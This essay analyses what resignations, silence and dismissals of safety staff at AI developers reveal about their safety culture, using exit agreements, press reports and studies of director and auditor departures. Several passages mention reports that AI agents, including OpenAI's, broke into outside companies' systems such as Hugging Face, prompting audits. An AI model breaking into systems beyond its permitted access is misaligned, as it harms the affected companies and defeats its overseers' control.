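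In 2024, four people publicly criticised OpenAI or its readiness as they left or soon afterwards: Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo, Miles Brundage and Rosie Campbell. Four resignations give a ratio of 57 with the first set of invented averages, but only 3.6 when the extra resignation a year is added to the averages. Nobody knows the real averages, so anyone who reads those four exits as near-proof of a broken culture is assuming that few of the four would have left a well-run company. That may be true of Leike, who complained about how OpenAI in particular had treated his team, but it is harder to believe of Brundage, who thought that no developer was ready.

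One resignation can also prompt others, directly or through news coverage. Campbell's was partly a reaction to earlier ones. In the extreme case, if one departure would set off two more at any company, good or bad, three resignations are no more informative than one. Robinson and Liguori resigned within about six weeks of Coxon, and his reception may have made it easier for them to go public. They may just as well have been reacting to the same troubling events as he was, including the summer's disclosures that AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. In either case, the three decisions would not be independent, so observers should not multiply their ratios together.

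Resignations with a common cause can be informative if that cause lies inside the company. When several people resign over the same management decision, it becomes more likely that the decision was bad, or at least that management misjudged how staff would take it. But their exits are not independent evidence of a bad culture in general.

### Resignations that managers could have prevented

Managers can often see a resignation coming, which the simple counting model leaves out. *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (2006), by the political scientist Scott Gehlbach, recasts Hirschman's account as a game between an organisation's leaders, who set its policy, and its members, who can leave or accept some loss to gain a say in it. Leaders in a game like this may soften a decision if they expect it to drive out people they need, in which case nobody leaves.

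The resignations an outsider sees are a selected group. They happen when managers misjudge how close someone is to leaving, or when managers understand this but decide that keeping the person would require them to give up too much. A resignation is most revealing in the second case, particularly if the person was asking for something modest.

If Alex Turner's account is right, Google DeepMind lost an alignment researcher when it could at least have read and answered his proposed red lines for government contracts. Coxon wanted developers to stop racing, which no manager could have granted to keep one researcher. His exit is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic listens to smaller requests.

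The same reasoning makes a year without resignations less reassuring. A company may have no resignations because it fixes the problems its staff raise, or because it pays them enough to put up with the problems.

### Access, claims and the next job

Coxon's sacrifice is better documented than Robinson's, but Robinson was better placed to judge his employer. He worked on OpenAI's safety reports, so he repeatedly saw how the company acted when a bad result might delay a product. An outsider who wants to know how these companies behave should give more weight to his criticism of OpenAI's pace than to Coxon's criticism of Anthropic, even without knowing what Robinson gave up by resigning.

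A departing employee's access to the facts helps outsiders only if the employee discloses some of them. A specific claim is riskier to invent than a general one because it is easier to contradict. OpenAI could have published figures to refute Leike's complaint about computing power, for instance, but Sam Altman conceded the point. The claim that a company is gambling with people's lives can't be tested this way, so an insincere person can make it as safely as a sincere one.

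A general claim from a former employee may be true and important, but it adds little if thousands of people who have never worked at an AI developer also believe it. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, in which the typical machine learning researcher put a 5 percent chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question was about people losing control of advanced AI. Those researchers reached that view without inside knowledge of Anthropic in 2026.

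The next job affects the cost of leaving. Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether, so, unlike Leike, he was not joining a competing developer that could make up for his lost shares. A move into campaigning or policy work falls in between, because it usually pays less than building models, but a famous resignation may be what gets someone the job.

### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly backed much of Coxon's account while keeping their jobs at Anthropic. Marks also wrote that commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors keep developers building, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", not a reliable way to align them. Paddo quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," and notes that Amodei also published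 a plan to keep building.

Support from people who stay is useful because the usual suspicions about leavers don't apply to them. They have no departure to justify, and their own shares may lose value if they alarm investors. Nolan observes that key staff still at the company had not publicly endorsed previous resignations in this way.

But agreeing that AI is dangerous is less risky for an employee at Anthropic than almost anywhere else. The company has long presented itself as the developer most worried about safety, and Amodei's reply suggests that nobody would get in trouble for saying so. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to" find one is more telling. It is unflattering to the company and to Hubinger, whose job is to do that work, so an outsider can treat it as good evidence about the state of the research.

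Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone is weaker evidence. It is close to the 10 percent from the 2022 survey, although he was talking about the next decade and the survey set no deadline. He, Marks and Coxon also worked for the same company and presumably heard many of the same arguments, so their views are hardly independent evidence of the size of the risk. They are better evidence of what people at Anthropic believe, though those who answered a viral post in public may not be typical. Lambert accepts that many employees of leading developers share Coxon's views but isn't sure they are a majority.

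Hubinger and Coxon disagreed about Anthropic's conduct. According to The Next Web, Hubinger also wrote that he believed the company was "trying its best", while Coxon thought it was acting irresponsibly. Paddo concludes that the dispute was never about the facts, which seems right for the facts about the danger. But when Coxon resigned, neither he nor his colleagues told outsiders whether Anthropic breaks its own safety rules.

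### Publicity, grievance and ideology

Sceptics have offered several other explanations for safety resignations, including a commercial one. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that when insiders warn that their products could wipe out humanity, they are telling the world that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. He says the fantasy of extinction also distracts from the damage AI is already doing.

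Coxon had tried to preempt this by writing in his thread that the fear was "not a marketing stunt", and the shares he gave up are evidence that he was sincere. Seymour's argument could still hold, because an honest warning can work as advertising if investors hear only that the technology is immensely powerful. But Coxon also suggested that the world might eventually need a temporary ban on improving AI models, and it is hard to see how that would help anyone raise money to improve them. The argument applies better to executives who warn of catastrophe while preparing a share sale than to a researcher who leaves the industry.

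Others suspected an organised campaign, and there was some organisation. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted, and Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert suspects, without claiming to know, that Coxon also told AI safety advocacy groups in advance and asked them to spread the word. He calls this opportunistic media coordination and regards it as normal practice. Such coordination is poor evidence about sincerity, because someone who believes the public is in danger and someone who wants to be famous would both want a large audience and ring a newspaper first.

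Grievance is a more reasonable suspicion in general, since people who fall out with their managers often come to think badly of the whole company. Little supports it in Coxon's case. Some of his critics went through his personal life and the metadata of his X account, which Lambert dismisses as scapegoating, and more established researchers who knew of him vouched for his intentions. He also credited Anthropic's staff with understanding the risks. Leike's case is harder because his team couldn't get the computers it was promised, which gave him both a grievance and a legitimate safety complaint. The grievance gives readers a reason to check the complaint, and Altman's reply largely confirmed it.

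The argument from ideology is the most serious of these because it grants that the people who resign are sincere. Lambert believes Coxon acted in good faith, but he also thinks many employees of leading developers, especially Anthropic, are out of touch. He says they work with "a religious energy" that distorts their view of technical progress. Many bet on AI early and have repeatedly been right, which he thinks makes them overconfident in their next forecast. He especially objects to the idea that AI will soon improve itself so quickly that people lose control, because he expects human bottlenecks and the models' uneven abilities to slow it down. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he takes the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological disasters seriously.

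A defender can reply that people may share a belief because it is correct, and that the 2022 survey found similar worries among machine learning researchers generally. Those who joined early because they expected rapid progress were right about that. But Lambert's point affects the evidence whoever is right about extinction. If a shared outlook leads people to resign from careful and careless companies alike, it adds the same number of exits to both, just as prior worry did in the worked example. The objection is weakest against resignations in which the person names something the employer did that a more careful company would not have done.

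## What keeps departing staff silent?

Outsiders learn most from a resignation when the departing employee names something specific the employer did. Companies have good reason to discourage such statements, and until May 2024 OpenAI used contracts to do so.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a general release, which waives legal claims against an employer. The release included a non-disparagement agreement. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported in Vox on 17 May that the agreement banned former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later spoke out, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

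Confidentiality agreements are normal in Silicon Valley, and some employers pay leavers extra for a promise not to criticise them. OpenAI offered nothing extra and threatened to take back equity that leavers had already earned. Start-up staff often accept a lower salary in exchange for equity, and once it vests they think of it much like wages already in the bank. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, called the threat "egregious and unusual" in a comment to Vox that Business Insider reprinted.

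New employees' contracts reportedly mentioned a release to sign on departure, but not the ban on criticism inside it. When they left, a letter gave them 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their vested "units", as OpenAI called its equity, according to a second Vox article, published on 22 May and quoted by the blogger Hasnain. The same article described two cases in which the exit papers expired after seven days. A court might have refused to enforce the agreement, because a contract normally requires each side to give the other something new, but a former employee would have had to risk a fortune on a lawsuit to find out.

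Daniel Kokotajlo quit in April 2024 and refused to sign. He told *The New York Times* that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his wealth. Being willing to lose it was a stronger signal than giving up unvested shares, as Jacob Coxon did in 2026, because Kokotajlo could have left OpenAI and kept everything by signing. OpenAI soon promised to leave everyone's vested equity alone, so he may have lost nothing, but he couldn't have known that when he refused.

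After the first Vox article, an OpenAI spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources close to the company took this as a change of policy. The next day Sam Altman admitted that the exit papers had included a provision about cancelling equity. In a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that he was embarrassed and "did not know this was happening".

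The second Vox article cast doubt on this. It included incorporation papers from April 2023 that Altman had signed, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the exit letter. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman knew. He may have signed them without reading closely. In that case, a threat to employees' savings had lasted about five years without his noticing it.

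Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI promised its former employees, in a memo that CNBC saw, that it would not cancel any vested units or enforce the non-disparagement terms. It made an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Some observers wondered whether OpenAI had written to its best-informed critics. They had no evidence that it had left anyone out, but this was hard to rule out because the agreements were secret and anyone still bound by them couldn't say so.

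Press coverage very probably hastened the reversal. If Kwon was right, OpenAI had noticed the problem in April, around the time Kokotajlo was refusing to sign, and might eventually have fixed it anyway. But it publicly promised to change the papers only after Vox described them.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts that in June a group of insiders that included Kokotajlo accused OpenAI of using hardball tactics, including these agreements, to stop staff from voicing concerns. In July, *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They alleged that OpenAI had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to government whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures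 and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. If the allegation was correct, OpenAI's agreements restricted both public criticism and contact with officials who could have examined confidential evidence without publishing it.

Because of these agreements, the silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 doesn't show that they approved of the company. Even Jan Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", and took several days to explain why. Miles Brundage and Rosie Campbell, who left later that year, gave their reasons more freely. The end of the agreements may have helped, but they may also have had more to worry about, or have followed Leike's example.

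### Exit terms since 2024

AI developers do not routinely publish the documents that departing employees sign, so outsiders have to rely on the companies' promises and on what former employees are able to say.

OpenAI's record since 2024 is consistent with its promise. Zoë Hitzig, Caitlin Kalinowski and David Robinson all criticised the company in public, and no report suggests that any of them lost vested equity for it.

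Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that its severance agreements had included them by default, though it had never tied them to vested equity. He said the company was removing them and would not enforce old ones against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. In the 2025 version of its responsible scaling policy, Anthropic promised that any remaining clause would leave people free to raise such concerns and to disclose that the clause existed. A former employee whose complaint was not about safety might have less protection.

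Less is public about Google DeepMind. Press reports in April 2025 described non-compete terms that kept some of its British staff from joining rivals for up to a year, on full pay. Such terms don't ban criticism, but someone on paid leave could still lose that salary. Alex Turner's essay suggests that at least some people can leave Google DeepMind and criticise its managers in detail.

A severance agreement can still restrict what someone says years after they sign it. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Meta, signed one with a non-disparagement clause in 2017. When her memoir *Careless People* came out in March 2025, Meta took her to arbitration, and the arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting it. The case did not involve AI safety staff, and a 2017 contract is poor evidence of what Meta asks them to sign now, but anyone at Meta who is offered severance pay has probably heard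 of the case.

### Confidentiality, money and colleagues

Dropping a non-disparagement agreement does not release anyone from confidentiality. A former employee may be free to call a company reckless but not to publish the test result that convinced them. The specific claims that would be most informative to outsiders are also the most likely to break a confidentiality agreement, which makes the vaguer resignation statements hard to judge. Someone who says only that a developer moves too fast may have no particular incident in mind, or may have several that they can't describe.

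Staff with unvested shares have a reason to delay leaving, and former staff with vested shares have a reason not to damage the company. Both pressures grow before a stock-market listing, when a scandal could lower the share price. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported in August that several safety and ethics leaders had left OpenAI ahead of its planned listing. One was Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led AI safety teams there. Like Heidecke, Achiam and Bakalar, she left without a public protest. Any of them who still held OpenAI shares had a financial reason to stay silent, whatever they thought of the company.

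Until a company goes public, its staff usually depend on it to arrange chances to sell their shares. In a tender offer, investors buy shares from employees at a set price, and the company can decide who takes part and how much each person can sell. The documents leaked to Vox in 2024 gave OpenAI broad power to stop former employees from selling. CNBC reported that June that in some past offers OpenAI had let current employees sell up to $10 million but former employees only $2 million. OpenAI then said it would treat both groups alike. A company with this discretion can discourage criticism without threatening anyone, because people waiting to sell can see that it would be unwise to annoy it.

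The job market is small too. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and many of the outside groups that study them need the companies' cooperation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, had examined OpenAI's internal records with the company's permission. It declined to comment when OpenAI dismissed three researchers in 2026, two of whom had worked on the investigation METR was examining. It may have wanted to protect its access, or it may have thought the personnel dispute was none of its business.

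Departing staff may also stay quiet to protect their colleagues. If the head of a safety team denounces the company, management may be less willing to give the remaining team computing time or listen to its test results. Robinson dealt with this by blaming the pace of work rather than his former colleagues. Departing staff who believe that good researchers should stay at AI developers have another reason not to embarrass those who do.

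### Dismissals that colleagues may read as warnings

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, after she opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her because she had discriminated against a male employee. According to CNN, Beiermeister called the accusation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. TechSpot reports that the company dismissed her after a leave of absence, and that its own advisory council on well-being had also asked it to reconsider the adult mode.

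The council's request makes her objection look reasonable, but it has no bearing on whether she discriminated against anyone, and nobody has published evidence that would settle that question. The two accounts could both be partly true, since managers may act faster on a genuine complaint when they already find the person troublesome.

The second dispute is better documented but no easier to resolve. On 1 October 2026 the *Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. They were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

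Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of how its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was auditing the incident. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports Korbak's account that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but was given no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said a manager had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups. Wang, a programme manager, said she was given a quite different reason, that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake.

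In a joint letter on 8 October, the three fired researchers denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's newest models to the news site The Information. They also said Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material. OpenAI replied that the violations went beyond contact with an outside evaluation group, but it did not tell TechCrunch which policies they had broken. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) found no report of an outside review of either account.

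According to later reports, OpenAI looked at the researchers' personal phones during its investigation and learned that their Signal messages with Ryan Greenblatt deleted automatically. Greenblatt then worked for Redwood Research, which had joined METR in the Hugging Face inquiry. People hiding a leak would use disappearing messages, but so would people who care about privacy, as many AI safety researchers do. Deleted messages also can't be used to clear anyone. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which 20 House Democrats called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers". The lawmakers evidently did not yet know what the three had shared, with whom, or why that justified dismissal, since they asked OpenAI these questions in the same letter.

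OpenAI could have had a legitimate reason to fire the three safety researchers. Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which any company would want to protect. The lawyer Charlie Bullock, whom Nolan quotes, knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety groups and thought there probably shouldn't be one. OpenAI also had some basis for fearing leaks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) mentions the arrest of an OpenAI engineer who was accused of bugging an executive meeting room and has pleaded not guilty.

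OpenAI had also tolerated some open criticism. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026) notes that in September, while still employed there, Korbak posted that he was "very happy that I'm allowed to say" he was unhappy with much of what the company did. OpenAI dismissed him within weeks. Depending on whether they trust the company, readers will see the post as proof that it lets staff speak or as a possible reason for the dismissal. The timing alone isn't enough to show which reading is right, because all three dismissed researchers were also doing unusually sensitive work during those weeks.

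Wang drew a lesson for those who remained: "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". OpenAI denied this in an internal memo that also endorsed the three researchers' recommendations, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). But even if the company's reasons were sound, colleagues may become more cautious because they can see that people who worked closely with outside evaluators lost their jobs, and they don't know precisely what those people did wrong. OpenAI may have withheld the details for legal reasons, but staff who don't know what is forbidden will probably avoid anything close to it.

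So far the main evidence for such a chilling effect comes from the three, who have an obvious interest in the matter. The dismissals did not silence everyone, since Robinson published his essay within days of the first reports. But he was already leaving, and the warning matters most to people who want to stay.

A similar dispute had arisen in 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. The Decoder reported at the time that nobody outside the company knew what information was involved. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers, and that the company had been angry about a memo he sent to the board on poor security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

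### What happens to people who speak

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, is the best-known study of the personal consequences of speaking out. It covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of the cases, more than auditors (10 percent) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7 percent). Among the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said they had been dismissed, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly as a result.

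That figure comes from a few dozen people at most, relies on their own accounts, and covers only serious cases that became public. It leaves out employees who raised a problem quietly and got it fixed, which makes speaking up look more dangerous than it usually is. But it also leaves out those who kept quiet because they expected severe punishment.

Survey estimates of retaliation in ordinary workplaces vary widely. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American research group, found that about a fifth of US employees who reported misconduct in 2013 said they suffered retaliation. In its 2020 survey, the figure was 79 percent. Retaliation is very unlikely to have increased that much in seven years, so much of the rise probably reflects changes in the questions or in what people count as retaliation.

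*The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* (2021), by the accounting researchers Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, provides better evidence that fear keeps people quiet. When American states made unemployment benefits more generous, which makes losing a job less costly, employees reported more workplace safety problems to the federal regulator. Since benefit levels have little to do with how dangerous a particular factory is, some of those workers had probably known of problems before and said nothing.

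Financial rewards also mattered in the fraud study. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in other industries. In health care, the government is often the customer, and whistleblowers can claim a share of the money it recovers.

AI researchers are in a different position from most of these employees. Someone who has already resigned can't be fired, and Leike found work at a competitor within the month. Unemployment benefits would mean little to someone with millions of dollars in shares. But that person may have more to lose by speaking, and usually gets no reward to offset the loss, because most protest resignations don't expose a fraud from which the government could recover money.

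### Companies with few public critics

Of the twelve people on the list of widely reported departures since 2024, eight worked at OpenAI, two at Anthropic, two at Google DeepMind and none at Meta. That is not enough evidence to conclude that Meta has the best safety culture of the four.

The number of critics depends partly on whom a company hires. OpenAI and Anthropic attracted many people by promising to put safety first, and those people are likely to protest if they think their employer has broken that promise. A developer that never emphasized safety may have fewer disappointed employees. OpenAI may also have more public critics because departing staff have known since May 2024 that they will not lose their vested equity for criticizing the company. If so, a reform that made OpenAI more open also made it look worse compared with its competitors.

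Departing staff's silence is most informative when they could easily have spoken. Suppose a company employs many safety staff and publishes its exit terms, and dozens of those staff have left, sold their shares and moved to jobs that don't depend on the industry. If none of them has complained publicly, that is decent evidence that the company handles safety well. If contracts or money keep most leavers quiet, a year without public criticism should hardly change anyone's mind.

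The stock-market listings may provide a partial test. Staff usually have to wait up to six months after a listing before they can sell their shares. If money is what keeps former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic quiet, more of them should start to speak once they have sold.

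## Do departures predict trouble in other companies?

Twelve widely reported departures from AI developers are too few for a statistical test of whether such exits predict trouble. Researchers have run that test on ordinary listed companies, where thousands of directors, auditors and employees have left and public records show what happened next. Departures from those companies tend to come before trouble, but an outsider can usually learn little from a single departure, and often even less from the official reason for it.

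### What American companies must report

A publicly traded company in the United States must report the loss of its auditor, the outside accounting firm that checks its accounts, on Form 8-K, normally within four business days. The company must state whether it dismissed the auditor or the auditor resigned, and describe any recent disagreements between them.

The departure of a director is another. If the director left over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive knows this, the company has to disclose it. Gerdes explains in *Boardroom Brawls* that this rule dates only from August 2004. For the previous 25 years, the duty applied only if the director wrote a letter describing the dispute and asked the company to make it public. The Securities and Exchange Commission had proposed the stricter version in 1978, dropped it when companies objected,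 and revived it after Enron collapsed.

The number of protests that outsiders can see depends heavily on rules like these. *Boardroom brawls* (Agrawal and Chen, 2017) studied directors who left amid disputes between 1995 and 2006. *Upheaval in the Boardroom* (Dewally and Peck, 2010) reports that in an early version of that sample, more than 42 percent of the cases came from 2005 and 2006, which make up a sixth of the period. The new rule probably accounts for much of the jump, though directors may also have become more quarrelsome after the accounting scandals.

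No comparable rule covers safety staff at AI developers. Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, files 8-Ks, but it had no duty to report that Alex Turner had resigned or why. If OpenAI or Anthropic lists its shares in the United States, it will have to report the departures of directors and a few top executives, but normally not that of the head of a safety team.

### Directors who leave unexpectedly

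The largest study of directors is Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz's *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* (2017). Independent directors sit on a company's board without working for the company, and many leave because they reach retirement age. To isolate unexpected departures, the three economists estimated each director's chance of staying another year, based on the director's age, attendance record and other commitments, and on the company's recent performance. They counted a departure as a surprise if that chance was above 75 percent.

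The working-paper version, Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015), covers 2,282 companies from 1999 to 2010. About 30 percent of the 7,154 departures were surprises by this definition. Several kinds of trouble became more common in the year after a surprise departure.

| Event in the next 12 months | Usual frequency | Increase after a surprise departure |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of past accounts because of irregularities | 1.6% | 0.4 percentage points |
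| Shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud | 3.8% | 0.9 percentage points |
| Extreme monthly fall in the share price | 13.8% | 1.3 percentage points |
| Any of these, or a takeover that investors disliked | 18.8% | 3.1 percentage points |

The companies' shares also did worse than those of companies that lost no independent director, by 0.3 to 0.4 percent a month after adjusting for risk. Expected departures, such as retirements, predicted none of this.

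Some of these increases are large in relative terms, with irregular accounts becoming about a quarter more likely, but a surprise departure is weak evidence about a particular company. A rise from 18.8 percent to about 22 percent multiplies the odds of trouble by roughly 1.2, so an observer who thought trouble as likely as not would move from 50 percent to about 55. A single resignation was similarly weak evidence in the worked example with invented numbers.

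Hardly any of these directors resigned in protest. Fahlenbrach and colleagues could isolate the announcement from other company news for 361 departures, and only two of the directors who left by surprise in that group cited a disagreement with management. Most of the directors gave no reason or said something like "too many commitments". Share prices still fell by 0.4 to 0.7 percent on average when companies announced surprise departures, so investors evidently suspected trouble, but the poor returns over the next year suggest that they underestimated it.

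The study is therefore more relevant to people like Johannes Heidecke and Chloé Bakalar, who left OpenAI without a public complaint, than to David Robinson. It gives outsiders some reason to take quiet departures seriously if they can tell which ones are surprising. That is easier with directors, many of whom retire at about 70, than with AI researchers, who are mostly young and change jobs often. Vesting dates might help. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first shares vested, which would have been surprising even if he had posted nothing about it.

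Trouble at AI developers would also be harder to measure. Lawsuits and corrected accounts go into public databases whether or not the company agrees, but outsiders often learn of a safety failure at an AI developer only because the developer discloses it. A secretive company could therefore lose many safety staff and still appear to have few incidents.

### Foresight or damage?

A director who sees trouble coming may leave to protect their reputation or to avoid the extra work that a crisis brings. But the departure might also cause the trouble, if the board loses its most watchful member and can't quickly replace them. Both explanations predict that trouble will follow a departure.

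Fahlenbrach and colleagues studied directors who died to test whether losing a director causes trouble or directors leave because they expect it. A death removes a director from the board but does not suggest that the director foresaw a scandal. If losing a director harms a company, trouble should follow deaths as well as resignations. In a sample with 124 deaths, they found no statistically significant increase in bad events overall and no decline in profitability. They concluded that directors mostly leave because they expect trouble.

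The test is clever but not very precise. When the economists repeated it with sudden deaths only, their best estimate was that losing a director raised the chance of a bad event by 3.6 percentage points. That is about as large as the original association, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They also found some evidence that deaths led to extreme falls in share prices, and accepted that they could not rule out a causal effect there.

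Deaths also remove directors more or less at random, while people who resign because they are worried may have been watching most closely. Losing them could do more harm than losing an average director. Fahlenbrach and colleagues discuss an earlier study of 108 sudden deaths, which found that share prices fell on average and that the fall came from cases where the director had been particularly important to the board.

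Departures are more likely to cause harm at an AI developer than on a corporate board. An independent director attends perhaps a dozen meetings a year, and the other directors can carry on without them. A safety researcher may run the tests that a launch decision depends on. If that researcher leaves and the company later has an accident, the departure may have contributed to it, and the researcher may also have been right about the risks.

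A third explanation is that existing trouble causes both the departure and the later bad event. A company short of time might skimp on testing, exhaust its safety staff and release a flawed model. The staff could then leave because they were tired, without having foreseen the flaw, and their departures would still predict it.

### Directors who leave in protest

Dewally and Peck studied resignations that more closely resemble protest resignations at AI developers. They collected 52 press announcements of outside directors resigning between 1990 and 2003, and compared the companies involved with 52 where a director had left without an announcement. In half of the public cases, the directors said they were busy. The researchers classified the other half as conflicts.

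When directors left over a conflict, share prices fell by 1.2 percent on the day of the announcement and by 3.1 percent over the few days around it. Prices hardly moved when directors said they were busy, so investors apparently distinguished between the two explanations. The fall after a conflict announcement was also several times larger than the one after a typical surprise departure in the bigger study.

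But many of the companies with conflicts were already visibly in trouble. More than half had reported a loss, compared with 8 percent of the companies where a director left quietly. Their accounts also showed signs that managers had been inflating earnings. The directors who protested tended to be finance professionals in their fifties who sat on the audit or pay committee, so they could see the relevant facts and had reputations to protect. Robinson and Jan Leike were in a similar position at OpenAI, since each had worked on the part of the business he criticised.

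In the year after the resignation, 58 percent of the companies with a conflict replaced their chief executive or another top manager, compared with 33 percent where the director had claimed to be busy and 4 percent where the director had left quietly. Companies with a conflict also beat the market by an average of 28 percent over six months. Dewally and Peck conclude that public criticism pushes weak boards to act.

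They also mention other explanations for the recovery. Share prices often recover after a bad period, the directors may have known that management changes were coming, and in some cases the departing director may have been the one blocking change. The recovery was only marginally significant and had mostly disappeared after a year. Seven of the 26 companies with conflicts dropped off the stock exchange, two of them through bankruptcy, and the researchers assumed that these seven matched the market in the months without data. That assumption makes the average too high if shareholders in the failed companies kept losing money.

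Even the label "conflict" is imprecise. Directors complained of uncooperative management in only 12 of the 26 cases, and in seven they gave no reason. With groups this small, a few misclassified cases could change the results noticeably.

Agrawal and Chen had a larger sample. They used about 1,100 resignation letters in company filings to identify 181 directors who had left because of a dispute. Gerdes reports that share prices fell significantly when the disputes became public, and fell more when the director was a company insider. The companies performed poorly before and after, and were more likely to lose their stock-exchange listing within a year.

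The larger fall for insiders suggests that investors give more weight to people who know the company from the inside, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn from safety staff. But the sample came from just 80 companies, most of them small, according to Fahlenbrach and colleagues. One angry director can matter a great deal at a small company that is running out of money, so the result may not apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are neither small nor short of investors.

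Entrepreneurs, venture capitalists and investment bankers were more likely than other directors to be involved in disputes, as were directors who had joined recently. When asked whether people with strong personalities were more prone to start disputes, Agrawal answered, "Probably." Coxon was new to Anthropic, but Robinson was not new to OpenAI, so friction involving newcomers can't explain all the AI cases.

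Directors rarely leave in protest, partly because leaving carries a legal risk. Courts in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, have suggested that directors who resign from a company in trouble may breach their duty to it. The cases involved the Chinese businesses Puda Coal and Fuqi. Safety staff don't owe their employer a director's duties, so they don't face this risk. A director's protest may therefore be a stronger signal than an employee's, other things being equal.

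### Auditors who resign and auditors who get fired

Auditors' departures are useful evidence because researchers have thousands of them to study and the records distinguish resignations from dismissals. But auditors are probably more like the outside groups that evaluate AI models than like safety staff.

Auditor resignations seem to be a worse sign. *Auditor resignation and risk factors* (Ghosh and Tang, 2015) found that in the three years after an auditor resigned, the former client was more likely to face a class-action lawsuit, have problems with its internal controls and be delisted from a national stock exchange. *Auditor resignations* (Shu, 2000) found that auditors were more likely to resign from clients with growing legal risks, and that investors reacted negatively to resignations, especially when litigation risk was high.

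Shu also found that auditors sometimes resign simply because the client no longer suits them. The evidence pointed to changes in the auditing firms more than in their clients. For instance, a large firm might drop small clients. AI researchers' preferences can also change. Someone who joined a company to do open-ended research might find that they now prefer academic life, and their departure would be little evidence of how the company treats safety.

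Auditors also often resign in response to bad news that is already public. *Evidence on the association between financial restatements and auditor resignations* estimates that when a company has to correct its past accounts, the odds of its auditor resigning rise sharply. In *How do investors react to auditor resignations?*, Choi, Mande and Son (2019) found that share prices fell from 60 days before a resignation was announced until at least 30 days after. Investors had evidently learned of some of the problems before the auditor left. Several of the 2026 resignations from AI developers likewise came after the companies had disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems, so part of what people might infer from those resignations was already public.

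The label "resignation" can be misleading. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* (2018) notes that a company may fire its auditor to avoid the embarrassment of a resignation, and that an auditor planning to resign may give the client time to arrange a handover. Whether the company has a replacement ready is a more practical clue. According to the paper, an earlier study by Lynch found no unusual price movement when companies announced an auditor's exit and replacement together. When they announced only the exit, share prices fell by 2.3 percent on average, and by 2.9 percent if the auditor had resigned.

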